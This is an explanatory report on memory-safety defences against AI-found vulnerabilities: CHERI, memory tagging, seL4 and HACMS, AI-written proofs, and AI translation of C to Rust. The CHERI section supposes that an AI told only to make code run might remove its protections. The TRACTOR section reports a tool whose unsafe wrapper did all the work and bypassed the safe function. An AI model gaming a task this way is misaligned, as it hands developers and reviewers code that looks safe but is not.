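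It is unclear how many companies published a roadmap in time. The request was voluntary, with no penalty for ignoring it and no system for tracking compliance. Even if every company had complied, the result by the start of 2026 would have been only plans, and Android needed about five years to go from its first efforts to an 84% reduction.

### Old code once AI can search it cheaply

Google's strategy relies on old code being fairly safe. But old code might have few reported vulnerabilities because people rarely look for them there, and AI makes looking much easier.

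Alexopoulos and colleagues considered this objection in 2022 and doubted that people search old code so differently from even older code, but some of their own evidence supports it. A researcher found a batch of flaws in Linux's code for USB devices through automatic testing in 2017, and reported another batch in 2019. Another team then tried a new testing method on versions that others had already tested extensively, and found still more. Two of the five longest-lived flaws in the study's verified data were USB flaws that such testing had uncovered, each after around 13 years. So old code can seem to have no flaws left when it still has some that current tools can't find. AI models are a new tool, and they have already found flaws that people had missed for many years.

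The half-life depends on how well people search, not only on the code. If AI made every flaw ten times as likely to be found in a given month, a half-life of 21 months would shrink to about two months. Attackers can search faster too, and they may need only one or two useful flaws.

Many memory flaws could remain in old C++ code. If new C++ starts with Google's historical rate of 1,000 memory flaws per million lines, a million lines would still contain about 18 flaws after ten years with Android's average flaw lifetime, or about 88 with the four-year average. The true number could be higher, because the lifetime data include only flaws that someone found.

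The objection doesn't weaken the case for writing new code in Rust, and AI search arguably strengthens it. Suppose defenders use AI to remove 90 of the 100 flaws in the earlier example, then go back to searching at the old rate. If the team still writes C++, it will have about 40 flaws a year later. If it has switched to Rust, it will have about 7, because new code no longer adds flaws to replace the ones removed.

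The objection is much stronger against leaving old code alone and waiting for its flaws to decay. Their half-life of 1.7 years is far longer than the six or seven months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. A project that starts using Rust today will get little benefit from decay in that time, so it also has to search its old code for flaws or replace the most exposed parts. In Chromium, Google has replaced the code that reads PNG images, web fonts and JSON (a common data format) with Rust versions. These components are a sensible place to start because they handle data from any website a user visits. AI translation from C to Rust may make more such replacements practical.

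## CHERI and other memory protection in processors

Replacing old C and C++ code takes years, so some engineers want processors to catch its memory errors instead. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is the most ambitious attempt. Programmers keep most of their code and recompile it, but every protected machine needs a new processor. The project began in 2010, and the first chips intended for products reached development boards in 2026.

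### How a capability stops a bad read

A CHERI processor replaces each ordinary pointer with a *capability*, which combines the address with bounds and permissions. The bounds set the range of memory that a program may reach through the capability, and the permissions determine whether the program may read that memory, write to it or run its contents as code.

Suppose the snack machine's program keeps the names of its ten snacks in cells 1000 to 1009, one name per cell.

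1. The compiler adds instructions that create a capability for the list, with bounds of 1000 and 1009 and permission to read.
2. A customer types 11, and the program tries to read the eleventh name, which would be in cell 1010.
3. The processor compares 1010 with the bounds before reading anything.
4. Because 1010 is outside them, the processor refuses and raises an error, which usually stops the program. An ordinary processor would have returned whatever was in cell 1010, perhaps a password.

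To stop an attacker from forging a capability with wider bounds, the processor keeps a hidden one-bit *tag* for each block of memory big enough to hold a capability. The tag is on only while the block contains a genuine capability. If a program writes ordinary data there, the processor turns the tag off and no longer accepts the contents as a pointer.

Programs can make new capabilities only from ones they already have, and never with wider bounds or more permissions. When the machine starts, the system holds one capability for all of memory, from which it makes all the others. *CHERI with a Linux on top* (Edge, 2025) describes these rules for the Linux news site LWN, based on a talk by Carl Shaw of the processor company Codasip.

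Bounds alone do not stop temporal errors, because an old capability keeps its bounds after the memory it points to has been given to another part of the program. CHERI systems can therefore wait to reuse freed memory until they have found all the old capabilities for it and cleared their tags. Watson and colleagues report that this method protects ordinary programs on CheriBSD, a CHERI version of the FreeBSD operating system, but not its kernel. The method also doesn't work for the *stack*, the memory that functions use for short-lived data, because programs reuse it too often.

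Sources disagree about whether CHERI provides temporal safety. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025), a study from the UK's defence laboratory, states that it does not and that nobody plans to add it. CheriBSD is a counterexample, and Faily later acknowledges that CHERI could stop temporal errors, probably at some cost in compatibility. The disagreement matters because half of Chromium's serious memory errors were temporal.

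Microsoft studied its critical vulnerabilities from 2019 and found that CHERI with temporal protection would have stopped more than two-thirds of the memory errors. If memory errors are 70% of serious vulnerabilities, CHERI would stop roughly half of all serious vulnerabilities. DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a market study for the UK government's technology department, puts this share at "up to 70%", which would require CHERI to stop every memory error.

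CHERI can also block flaws that nobody has patched. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Brooks Davis, one of CHERI's developers, reported that CHERI's memory safety mitigated a FreeBSD flaw that an AI model had found. But the attacked program typically crashes, which is much better than a break-in on a web server but could be dangerous in a drone's flight controller. Faily warns that developers must plan how each system will recover.

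### Isolating parts of a program

Code can access only memory it has a capability for, so a programmer can isolate a component by giving it few capabilities. For example, a photo app might use another company's library to open images. The app gives the library one capability for reading the image file and another for writing the finished picture. An attacker who takes over the library can't read the user's messages, because the library has no capability for them and can't forge one.

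Browsers get similar protection from sandboxes, but each sandbox uses extra memory. CHERI can separate many components within a single running program. Shaw cited an analysis of Linux kernel bugs from 2022 in which memory safety or isolation could have mitigated 87% of the high-severity flaws. In *AI Doesn’t Need a Kill Switch. It Needs Boundaries*, Wallace proposes isolating AI components in the same way, so that an attacker who compromises one can't take over the whole device.

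Isolation is less developed than memory safety. A programmer has to decide where to divide the program, which recompiling can't do. In Faily's study, teams could not find adequate instructions, and those who attended a community meeting thought people there disagreed about what isolation meant. Shaw's team was only starting to isolate parts of Linux in August 2025, and an organizer of the conference questioned whether isolation made sense for a kernel not designed for it.

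### From research project to first orders

The University of Cambridge and SRI International, a US research institute, started CHERI with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. They had a simple prototype running by 2011. In 2019 the UK began Digital Security by Design, a programme to bring the technology to industry. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* describes the programme as a £187 million initiative.

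The programme helped pay for Morello, an experimental processor that Arm made by adding CHERI to a design used in cloud computing. Arm made only a limited number of boards, for research, and they arrived in 2022. More than 40 companies tried CHERI through this and similar programmes. Microsoft announced a much smaller design, CHERIoT, also in 2022. In 2023 Codasip announced the first commercial CHERI core based on RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company can use. A core is a design for the computing part of a chip, so a customer still has to build a chip around it.

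SCI Semiconductor, a British company founded in 2022, is producing such a chip. Its ICENI controller, which uses a CHERIoT core, has repeatedly missed its planned dates. In mid-2024, Watson and colleagues reported that SCI expected to start shipping late that year. By October, eeNews Europe's *First CHERI RISC-V embedded chip and Early Access Programme* (2024) gave the date as 2025. In *Project Sunburst*, Ferris and Povey (2025) gave the plan as first chips at the end of 2025 and high volumes in early 2026. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) showed one of the first chips in March.

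By September 2026 SCI had orders worth more than £2 million and government contracts worth £7.7 million, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026). Demand exceeded what the company could make, but the sums are small for the chip industry, and most of the money comes from governments.

Codasip's business now also depends on CHERI. It sold its low-end processor business for a reported $14.5 million and develops only processors with CHERI. Its chief executive sees stronger demand for secure designs, especially from defence and critical infrastructure. Jon Peddie Research's *Onsemi picks up Codasip’s low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million* (2026) gives another reason for the change: basic RISC-V cores are hard to sell when customers have so many alternatives.

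RISC-V standardization has also fallen behind schedule. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* set final approval for August 28, 2025. Two months later, the organization's architecture committee was still discussing how to organize and name the CHERI extension, according to the *RISC-V Tech Journal*. The compiler project LLVM used draft 0.9.8.2 when it added initial support in May 2026 (*Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)*, 2026), so the standard was at least nine months late.

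SCI avoided this delay by using CHERIoT's own specification, which its developers had last changed in December 2024. If each chip maker used a different specification, programmers would have to support several versions of CHERI.

### What CHERI costs

CHERI's hardware overhead is modest. It added less than 6% to the area of Morello's processor cores and caches. Codasip can build the same core with or without CHERI, which allows a cleaner comparison. Its X730 needs less than 5% more area than the ordinary version and runs CHERI code less than 5% slower.

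Arm gave itself only about a year to prototype Morello, so the prototype's speed is less representative of a mature design. The smallest measured slowdown, on a retuned version, was 5.7%. Watson and colleagues estimate that a mature design would be 1.8% to 3% slower. The measurement and the estimate both come from tests of spatial safety, and exclude the additional time needed to search memory for old capabilities.

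CHERI also uses more memory. One tag bit for every 128 bits of memory adds about 0.8%, and each pointer doubles in size, from 64 bits to 128. Larger pointers make little difference to a program that mostly processes numbers, but a program with many pointers can need noticeably more memory. Shaw had no measurements of this in 2025.

Most application code needs few changes to run on CHERI. Watson and colleagues adapted about six million lines of desktop software in three staff-months, changing roughly 1,600 lines (0.026%). The FreeBSD kernel needed changes to 1.4% of its lines because kernels manipulate pointers directly. DSIT expects recompiling telecoms software for CHERI to take less effort than moving it to Rust.

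The number of changed lines can understate the work of moving software to Morello. Faily studied 15 teams that spent up to a year moving defence-related software to it. One team changed 39 lines of a 216,650-line library and added ten more to set up its build tools. Teams sometimes took a long time to find the lines that needed changing. A widely used build tool also misidentified Morello because its check relied on 64-bit machines having 64-bit pointers.

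Many of the teams had to scale back their projects. Faily groups the causes into six kinds: missing software dependencies, limited knowledge, missing tools, poor performance, an unstable platform and old code that was hard to adapt. One popular networking framework at times lost 35% of its throughput. Faily could not determine how much of the slowdown came from CHERI and how much from Morello or mistakes in porting. Most of these problems are typical of an experimental machine, but a company considering CHERI still has to pay for the engineers' time.

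### Chips wait for software, and software waits for chips

DSIT describes a circular problem. Chip makers don't want to produce a processor that has no software, and programmers don't want to write software for a processor that doesn't exist. Customers could break the deadlock by asking for safer machines, but most don't know about the risk. Each side is acting sensibly. A chip maker that goes first, for example, pays for the extra chip area and gets almost no sales.

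Britain tried to solve this by paying for Morello before there was a market. That worked fairly well for software. By 2024 CheriBSD had about 10,000 recompiled packages, compared with 24,000 for ordinary Arm machines, although for some of them the developers knew only that the code compiled, not that it worked. By August 2025 Linux developers had a kernel running with capabilities for all its pointers.

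Hardware has progressed more slowly. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that most organizations still depended on prototypes, development boards or reprogrammable chips that imitate a CHERI processor. The alliance, an industry group that promotes CHERI, lists the main barriers as too few production chips, limited commercial demand, fragmented tools, skills shortages, certification gaps and unfinished standards. In its interim findings, Finney's *CHERI Adoption Programme* (2026) lists the shortage of chips, including ones that can run Linux, first among the obstacles.

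The deadlock is weaker in some markets than in others. DSIT expected makers of embedded devices to adopt CHERI first, because the processors are cheap and many of the devices have little legacy software. Carmakers and telephone companies have more to gain but replace their technology slowly. DSIT thought phone makers were unlikely to adopt CHERI soon, because it would compete for chip space with features that customers want more.

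### Memory tagging

Phones have instead received a weaker protection called *memory tagging*. Arm announced its version, the Memory Tagging Extension, in 2018. Software gives each 16-byte block of memory a label from 0 to 15 and puts the same label in the pointer. If the labels don't match when the program uses the pointer, the processor can report an error. (Arm calls these labels tags, but they are unrelated to CHERI's hidden one-bit tags.)

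The label fits into unused bits of an ordinary pointer, so most programs need no changes. But there are only 16 labels, so if the system chooses them at random, a stray pointer has a one in 16 chance of matching. An attacker with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 48% of the time, and one who learns the right label doesn't have to guess. Watson and colleagues note that attackers have bypassed earlier defenses based on random secrets within a couple of years. CHERI's bounds check doesn't rely on a secret and gives the same result every time.

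Memory tagging is still useful because it catches most accidental errors, which helps developers find and fix them. Failed attacks may also crash the program and alert its owner. Software can also give neighbouring objects different labels, which reliably catches a program that reads or writes just past the end of an object.

Google's Pixel 8 became the first phone to offer Arm's memory tagging in October 2023, five years after Arm announced it. Owners had to turn it on in the developer settings. Apple went further in September 2025 with Memory Integrity Enforcement, which is always on in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. It combines a stricter form of tagging with software that keeps different types of data apart. It protects the kernel and more than 70 system processes.

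Apple could do this because it designs the processor, writes the operating system and sells the phone. Its chip designers knew the system would use the feature, and its programmers knew when the chip would arrive. For many other phones, one company designs the core, another builds the chip, Google supplies Android and the phone maker decides which features to enable. Any of these companies can delay the others. Google controls both the chip design and the system for its Pixel phones, which probably helped it go first.

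CHERI's developers, Watson and colleagues, expected its first commercial uses to be in systems where one company controls both hardware and software, such as the small security processors inside larger chips. The makers of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, have since announced that its next version will support CHERI.

### Which delays AI could shorten

AI could probably shorten the software work most. It could find code that makes wrong assumptions about pointers, write missing documentation and adapt the large programs that CHERI still lacked in 2024, including the JavaScript engine inside Chromium. CHERI suits this kind of work because the processor reports many mistakes as soon as a test triggers them. AI would save little time on ordinary applications, though, since adapting six million lines took only three staff-months.

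An AI told only to make a program run might also remove the protection. One of Faily's teams could not tell whether an error was a bug it could work around or a deliberate security feature. Faily also found that some default compiler settings reduced safety to preserve compatibility. Developers would need to check that the finished program works and still has the intended bounds.

AI has less room to speed up fabrication. CHERIoT's developers last changed the instruction set in December 2024, and ICENI was on a development board 15 months later. Epoch AI expects open-weight models to catch up at hacking in less than half that time. AI might shorten the design and testing within those 15 months, but a factory still has to make the chips, and a serious mistake can mean making them again. AI can also help draft and test a standard, but competing companies still have to agree on the result.

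Even well-engineered software may need documentary evidence to be certified. Aircraft software, for example, needs records of its requirements, design and testing, and many of CHERI's open-source components lack them. AI could write these records quickly, but assessors also want to know how people developed the software, and they may not accept documents written years later.

In November 2025 the UK announced £21 million to help bring CHERI into use, according to the CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge. *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026) identifies assurance, procurement and supply chains as barriers to adoption, alongside technical ones.

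The longest delay comes after the chips go on sale. Wallace notes that products in critical infrastructure may stay in service for 10, 15 or even 20 years. If a utility replaced its equipment evenly over 15 years and bought only CHERI machines from 2027, half its equipment would still be unprotected in mid-2034. AI can't shorten this delay much unless the utility pays to replace working machines early.

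CHERI can help owners of older machines sooner if developers use it for testing. Companies that moved software to Morello found flaws they hadn't known about, because the processor stopped the program when an error occurred. One of Faily's teams recommended testing software on Morello even when the finished product would run on ordinary chips. Developers could then patch the software on existing machines, although testing reveals only the errors that the tests trigger.

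## seL4, HACMS and software proved correct

CHERI stops a program when it makes a memory error. *Formal verification* shows before the program runs that certain errors can't occur. Engineers write a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program should do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program does it. Attackers can't find a flaw that the proof rules out, however good their AI is, so defenders don't need a head start on that flaw.

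The technique takes so much work that few companies have used it. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that Australian researchers proved correct in 2009. The proof took about nine times as much work as the kernel. AI has since made proofs much less work to write, and in the autumn of 2026 several companies published proofs about software already in use.

### What the researchers proved

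A test of the snack machine tries a few numbers on the keypad, while a proof covers every number. The specification might require that a customer who pays and types a number from 1 to 10 gets the snack in that slot, and that the coin box stays shut whatever anyone types. The second requirement is an *invariant*, something that must stay true no matter what the program does. Engineers often write such claims as {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before the code C runs, Q is true afterwards. For this invariant, P and Q are both "the coin box is shut".

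seL4 is a *microkernel*. It contains only the functions that need unrestricted access to the hardware, and leaves drivers and everything else to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, connected three descriptions of it:

1. The abstract specification (4,900 lines) describes the effect of each request to the kernel, but not how the kernel achieves it.
2. The executable specification (13,000 lines) adds the data structures and algorithms.
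3. The C code (8,700 lines) is the kernel that actually runs.

The team proved that the executable specification *refines* the abstract one, meaning it can do only what the abstract one allows. They then proved that the C code refines the executable specification, so the C code can also do only what the abstract specification allows. As long as the proofs' assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, enters an endless loop or follows an invalid pointer.

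In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a later proof that the binary, the compiled program that the processor runs, matches the C code. On processors with this proof, a compiler bug can't silently invalidate the earlier proofs. Other proofs show that seL4 enforces *integrity* (a program can't change data without permission) and *confidentiality* (it can't learn information without permission).

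After student projects and an adaptation to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code, the proof exposed 144 more. Most were simple mistakes, such as typos and misread specifications, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it vulnerable.

### What the proof cost

The proof took about 20 person-years. Nine went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse, and 11 into proof work specific to seL4. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

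Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof took 20 person-years, which at 1,760 working hours a year is 4.7 hours per verified line, or 2.6 hours excluding time spent on reusable tools. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only six person-years, or about 1.4 hours per line.

Even at that lower rate, proving Android's 5 million lines of Rust correct would take about 4,000 person-years. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) cites a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts. For a small, critical program, though, the cost can be reasonable. Klein and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a high level of security certification. At that rate, certifying seL4 would have cost $87 million and given less assurance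 than the proof.

Engineers also have to repair the proof when they change the code. The cost depends less on the size of the change than on how many invariants it affects:

| Change to seL4 | Work to re-prove the kernel |
|---|---|
| A new request that combines existing ones (one day to design and write) | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, memory page tables and address spaces (several person-months) | 1.5–2 person-years |
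| A faster way to reply to messages (less than 5% of the code) | About 1 person-year |

The third change was small, but it broke assumptions that the rest of the kernel relied on. A browser or phone system changes every day, so it would need constant repairs of this kind. One common type of change disappears after a proof, because the verified code has no coding errors left to fix.

Extending the proofs to a new processor is also slow. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, finished proving the kernel's correctness on 64-bit Arm processors in April 2024, its integrity in April 2025 and its confidentiality in August 2026.

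### Flaws outside the proof

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the places where faults could remain. The proof leaves out the code that starts the machine and about 340 lines written directly in the processor's own instructions. It also assumes that the hardware works as its makers describe. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty driver for such a device could overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover *timing channels*, through which a program can learn secrets from how long operations take. Researchers at UNSW Sydney were still working on a proof for timing in 2026.

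A company can also lose the protection by choosing the wrong version of seL4 or setting it up badly. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that some configurations have no proof, and that a verified kernel does not make the whole system free of bugs.

The compiler CompCert shows how this can go wrong. Its author, Xavier Leroy, had proved that the programs it produces behave like the C code they came from. In 2011 the programming-language researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert. Fisher and colleagues explain that the CompCert bugs were all outside the proof, either in a part that Leroy had not verified or in the description of the hardware. Regehr's group tested CompCert for six processor-years and, in its verified middle stages, found none of the kinds of bugs they had found in every other compiler. The proof had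 worked, so attackers who face verified software will probably concentrate on whatever surrounds it.

### HACMS: attacking a helicopter in flight

seL4 had its most dramatic practical test in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program that DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. DARPA first gave a *red team* of professional hackers six weeks with several vehicles, including their source code. The team found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. In flight, they took control of a small quadcopter away from its operator. They could also have crashed Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself, or sent it anywhere they chose, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

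Researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a restricted language that prevents memory errors but does not guarantee that a program does the right thing. They also proved that the quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. After the researchers had worked for 16 months, the red team had another six weeks with all the code and documents, and could not break in by radio.

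Boeing's engineers, who were not experts in formal methods, used an approach that took less work for the helicopter. They moved its existing software, which ran on Linux, into a *virtual machine* (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them divide the software into isolated parts with narrow channels between them. They then rewrote the critical parts, such as encryption and communication with the ground, and left the camera software on ordinary Linux.

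This time DARPA gave the red team the source code and full administrator control of the camera's part of the system, as if they had already broken into it. In six weeks, the team could not break out of that part or disrupt the flight. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with people aboard while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. Some subsystems failed, but the aircraft kept flying safely.

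Most of the helicopter's software still had no proof of correctness. The test supports the narrower and more useful claim that a verified kernel of about 10,000 lines can contain a break-in elsewhere in the system. The test didn't cover hardware flaws, physical access or radio jamming, and the published accounts come from people who ran the program or built its technology. Six weeks of human effort is weak evidence of what an AI model would find in the unverified parts. The isolation proof is better evidence about AI attackers because it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

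### Why few products use seL4

DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre began studying seL4 in 2016 and has helped build products with it. The *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* also describe work on satellite software, a throwable robot for police and military use, and control systems for power and transport from the engineering company ABB. Many of these projects are still prototypes or evaluations, whereas more than 275 million cars contain QNX, a commercial microkernel without a comparable proof. Carmakers evidently want microkernels, but most have used ones that lack such a proof.

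Missing drivers are one reason. A company that chooses seL4 can't use Linux's drivers directly. It can run them inside a Linux virtual machine, as Boeing did, but then it still has to trust Linux with those devices. Verifying a driver requires an exact description of the device, and Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney notes that manufacturers' datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. The software company Galois verified an existing network driver written in C for a deployed system, but it had to replace seL4's own functions with simplified stand-ins.

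Formal verification also has few buyers, because of a deadlock like CHERI's that in this case also involves regulators. Regulators won't require verification until the tools are mature, and without a requirement there is little market to pay for better tools. Fisher reports in *Formal Methods at Scale* that after HACMS, Congress directed the Department of Defense to study the program's methods. A study does not oblige any supplier to use them, however. Fisher and colleagues add that software companies rarely pay for the damage caused by flaws in their products, so they have little reason to spend money on proofs.

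European rules may help a little. Until recently, the draft standard for operating systems under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act did not mention formal verification, so the maker of a verified kernel would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as scans for memory errors. Andronick proposed adding proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality as accepted protections, and the drafters agreed. The Act applies in full from December 2027.

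DARPA's *PROVERS* describes a 42-month successor program to build tools that make it easier for ordinary engineers to design verifiable software and to repair its proofs after a change. The program has its own red team. One of its projects, led by Collins Aerospace, uses seL4 and is developing AI agents that write specifications, code and proofs. At set points, people check the design and the properties to be proved.

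### AI learns to write the proofs

AI agents can already turn very long mathematical arguments into computer-checked proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. Axiom Math took 24 days to do the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* says the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

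Results on software in early 2026 were more modest. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small language model combined with conventional proof tools proved 77.6% of about 2,800 theorems from seL4, compared with 40.3% for the best conventional tool and 7.8% for the best earlier AI method. But many of the theorems were easy. Those it proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs, and it proved about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that another small model proved 52% of 660 theorems from important parts of seL4.

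Larger models working as agents did much better. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 took about 96 hours to write a 7,800-line proof about a compiler. A researcher on the project had earlier spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand. If that means at least three months, the AI was more than 20 times as fast. At that speed, the 11 person-years of work specific to seL4 would shrink to about six months. But this is a single case, and the researcher already knew how to do such a proof.

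In the autumn, companies turned to software that people use every day. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines, about 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for automatically testing open-source software, but Claude still found bugs in them that had gone unnoticed for years.

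On October 30 the security companies Zellic and V12 announced a proof that covers everything a complete Linux program does as it runs on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Experts guided the AI models that helped produce the proof.

Google DeepMind then verified key security properties of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the compiled code without changing it. The proofs show, for example, that an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.

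Google DeepMind and Anthropic both verified existing code. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues had recommended against this, because experts had to work out from the code what its programmers had intended. They found it easier to write a program and its proof together. The new results mean that a project may no longer have to rebuild its software to get a proof. The new proofs cover only chosen security properties, though, while the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel does.

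### Specifications and upkeep

Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Everyone agrees on what the agents had to prove, and mathematicians had already written a proof for them to follow. Software usually has neither advantage. The abstract specification of seL4 alone is 4,900 lines long, and somebody has to decide whether it describes what users want.

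If the snack machine's specification omits payment, engineers can prove the machine correct and it will still give away snacks. AI can draft specifications, but it could get a program's purpose wrong, write a bad specification, and then prove that the program meets it. In AlphaProof Code, people therefore guide the agent that writes the specifications. Other agents then work on the proofs without human help, and a proof checker rejects anything that does not match the approved specification.

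This division saves people from reading 6.5 million lines of proof. They still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules describing the processor, three times the length of seL4's C code. At 100 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about 260 hours to check them. Other projects can reuse the description of the processor, so the next one should take less time to review.

Engineers at Collins Aerospace (2026) try to make the review easier by having language models write specifications for *parsers*, the parts of a program that interpret incoming data. A person can inspect such a specification more easily than the finished code. DARPA attributes a significant share of successful attacks to faulty parsers, so they are a sensible target.

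Unlike mathematical theorems, programs also keep changing after somebody proves them correct. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes proving individual theorems as only part of the work. The author was more often held up by an earlier design decision that forced a rewrite of many definitions and proofs. AI agents should be good at such repairs, since the proof checker flags errors immediately. But a new feature often also needs a new specification, which a person has to approve. The proofs from autumn 2026 are too recent to show how much work it will take to maintain them over several years of updates.

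AI-written proofs could help soonest with widely used libraries. If a proof shows that a library lacks a certain kind of flaw, everyone running that version is already safe from it without installing anything. If attempting the proof uncovers a bug, the fix has to be distributed and installed like any other patch. A water plant that runs a ten-year-old version of the library gets no protection from a proof about the current one.

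## Using AI to rewrite old C code in Rust

Google left most of Android's old C++ in place because rewriting it by hand would have taken a huge amount of work. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Dan Wallach of DARPA cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of old code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. AI models now translate C into Rust for cents a line. The harder parts are making sure the new program does what the old one did and then getting people to use it.

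### Why translation is hard

In C, a pointer gives the location of a piece of memory. It doesn't show whether the code using it owns that memory, may only read it, or has to free it afterwards. Many memory errors happen when C programmers lose track of this. Rust's compiler rejects ordinary code unless it is clear which part of the program owns each piece of memory and how long other parts may use it. A translator therefore has to work out rules that aren't written in the C code.

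C2Rust, a tool that converts C by fixed rules, mostly keeps the C pointers and marks the code that uses them `unsafe`, so the Rust it produces still has the original flaws.

Wallach describes a C program that prints "Hello" and whatever name the user typed after the command. If the user forgets the name, the program crashes. C2Rust turns the program into more than 30 lines of unsafe Rust that crash in the same way. A person's translation takes a few lines of safe Rust and greets an empty name instead of crashing. The person's version is better, but it doesn't behave exactly like the original, so somebody has to decide which differences are acceptable.

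Literal translation also fails more often on larger programs. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that C2Rust's output compiled for 15 of 24 programs and passed the tests for only five. About 70% of the lines in the compiled translations were unsafe.

Language models do better because they can often infer the missing rules from the rest of the program. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes a C data structure with a pointer to data of an unspecified type. The type was clear only from a function elsewhere in the program. When Intel's translation tool, IDEAS, gave the model that function, the model chose the right type in all ten attempts.

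### The current method

IDEAS translates a program in small pieces and tests each one before going on:

1. Ordinary software divides the C program into functions, data structures and global variables, and sorts them so that each piece comes after the ones it depends on.
2. A language model translates one piece. It sees the relevant Rust code written so far and examples of how the C program uses the piece.
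3. The compiler checks the translation. A setting forbids unsafe code, so the model has to try again if it uses any.
4. The model writes a thin wrapper that lets the remaining C code call the new Rust code. The tool then runs the mixed program on the available tests.
5. If a test fails, the model translates the piece again. If all the tests pass, the tool moves on to the next piece.

The wrappers themselves need unsafe code. Developers can remove them once no C code is left that calls the Rust.

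*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a system that instead divides programs by feature. It translates interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. For a JavaScript interpreter, AI agents first removed features from the C version until it could do little more than print text. They translated that tiny interpreter into Rust, then restored the features one group at a time, testing the whole program at every stage. Each stage was small enough for the agents to handle and produced a program that could run.

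### TRACTOR and the 2026 results

DARPA started its program TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) in June 2025 with six teams. It wants automatic translations of the quality and style that a skilled Rust programmer would produce. Intel runs one of the teams. The University of Wisconsin–Madison leads another, which received $5 million to combine language models with formal verification (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a third team's work, which includes a tool for checking that the C and Rust versions are equivalent.

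MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the teams' tools independently. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden et al., 2026) describes two sets of small programs and three larger projects. The largest project, at about 100,000 lines, is a modified version of libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. The laboratory shows the teams some of the programs six months ahead and keeps others hidden. It scores correctness, safety, speed and how natural the Rust is.

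The safety of translated code is hard to score automatically. A Rust library that replaces a C one must offer the same functions to C programs, which requires some unsafe code. One team's tool produced a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that was supposed to call it, but the wrapper contained all the working code and never called the safe function.

*ORBIT* reports that the teams' tools correctly translated an average of 82.2% of the small programs in the first evaluation, with a range from 48.0% to 98.7%. On *CRUST-Bench*, a harder set of C projects, the best language model tested in early 2025 had solved 15% of the tasks, or 37% when it could use error messages to repair its work.

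Some of the best results of 2026 come from outside the six teams. Schesch and Ernst (2026), in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, gave an AI agent the whole program, let it choose its own strategy and then had it test the Rust against the C. The table compares their results with others from 2026:

| Source | C code translated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ORBIT* | 24 programs of up to 3,600 lines | 22 passed all tests |
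| Arvinte and Cornelius | 80 TRACTOR projects of 150–3,000 lines | 75 passed all tests |
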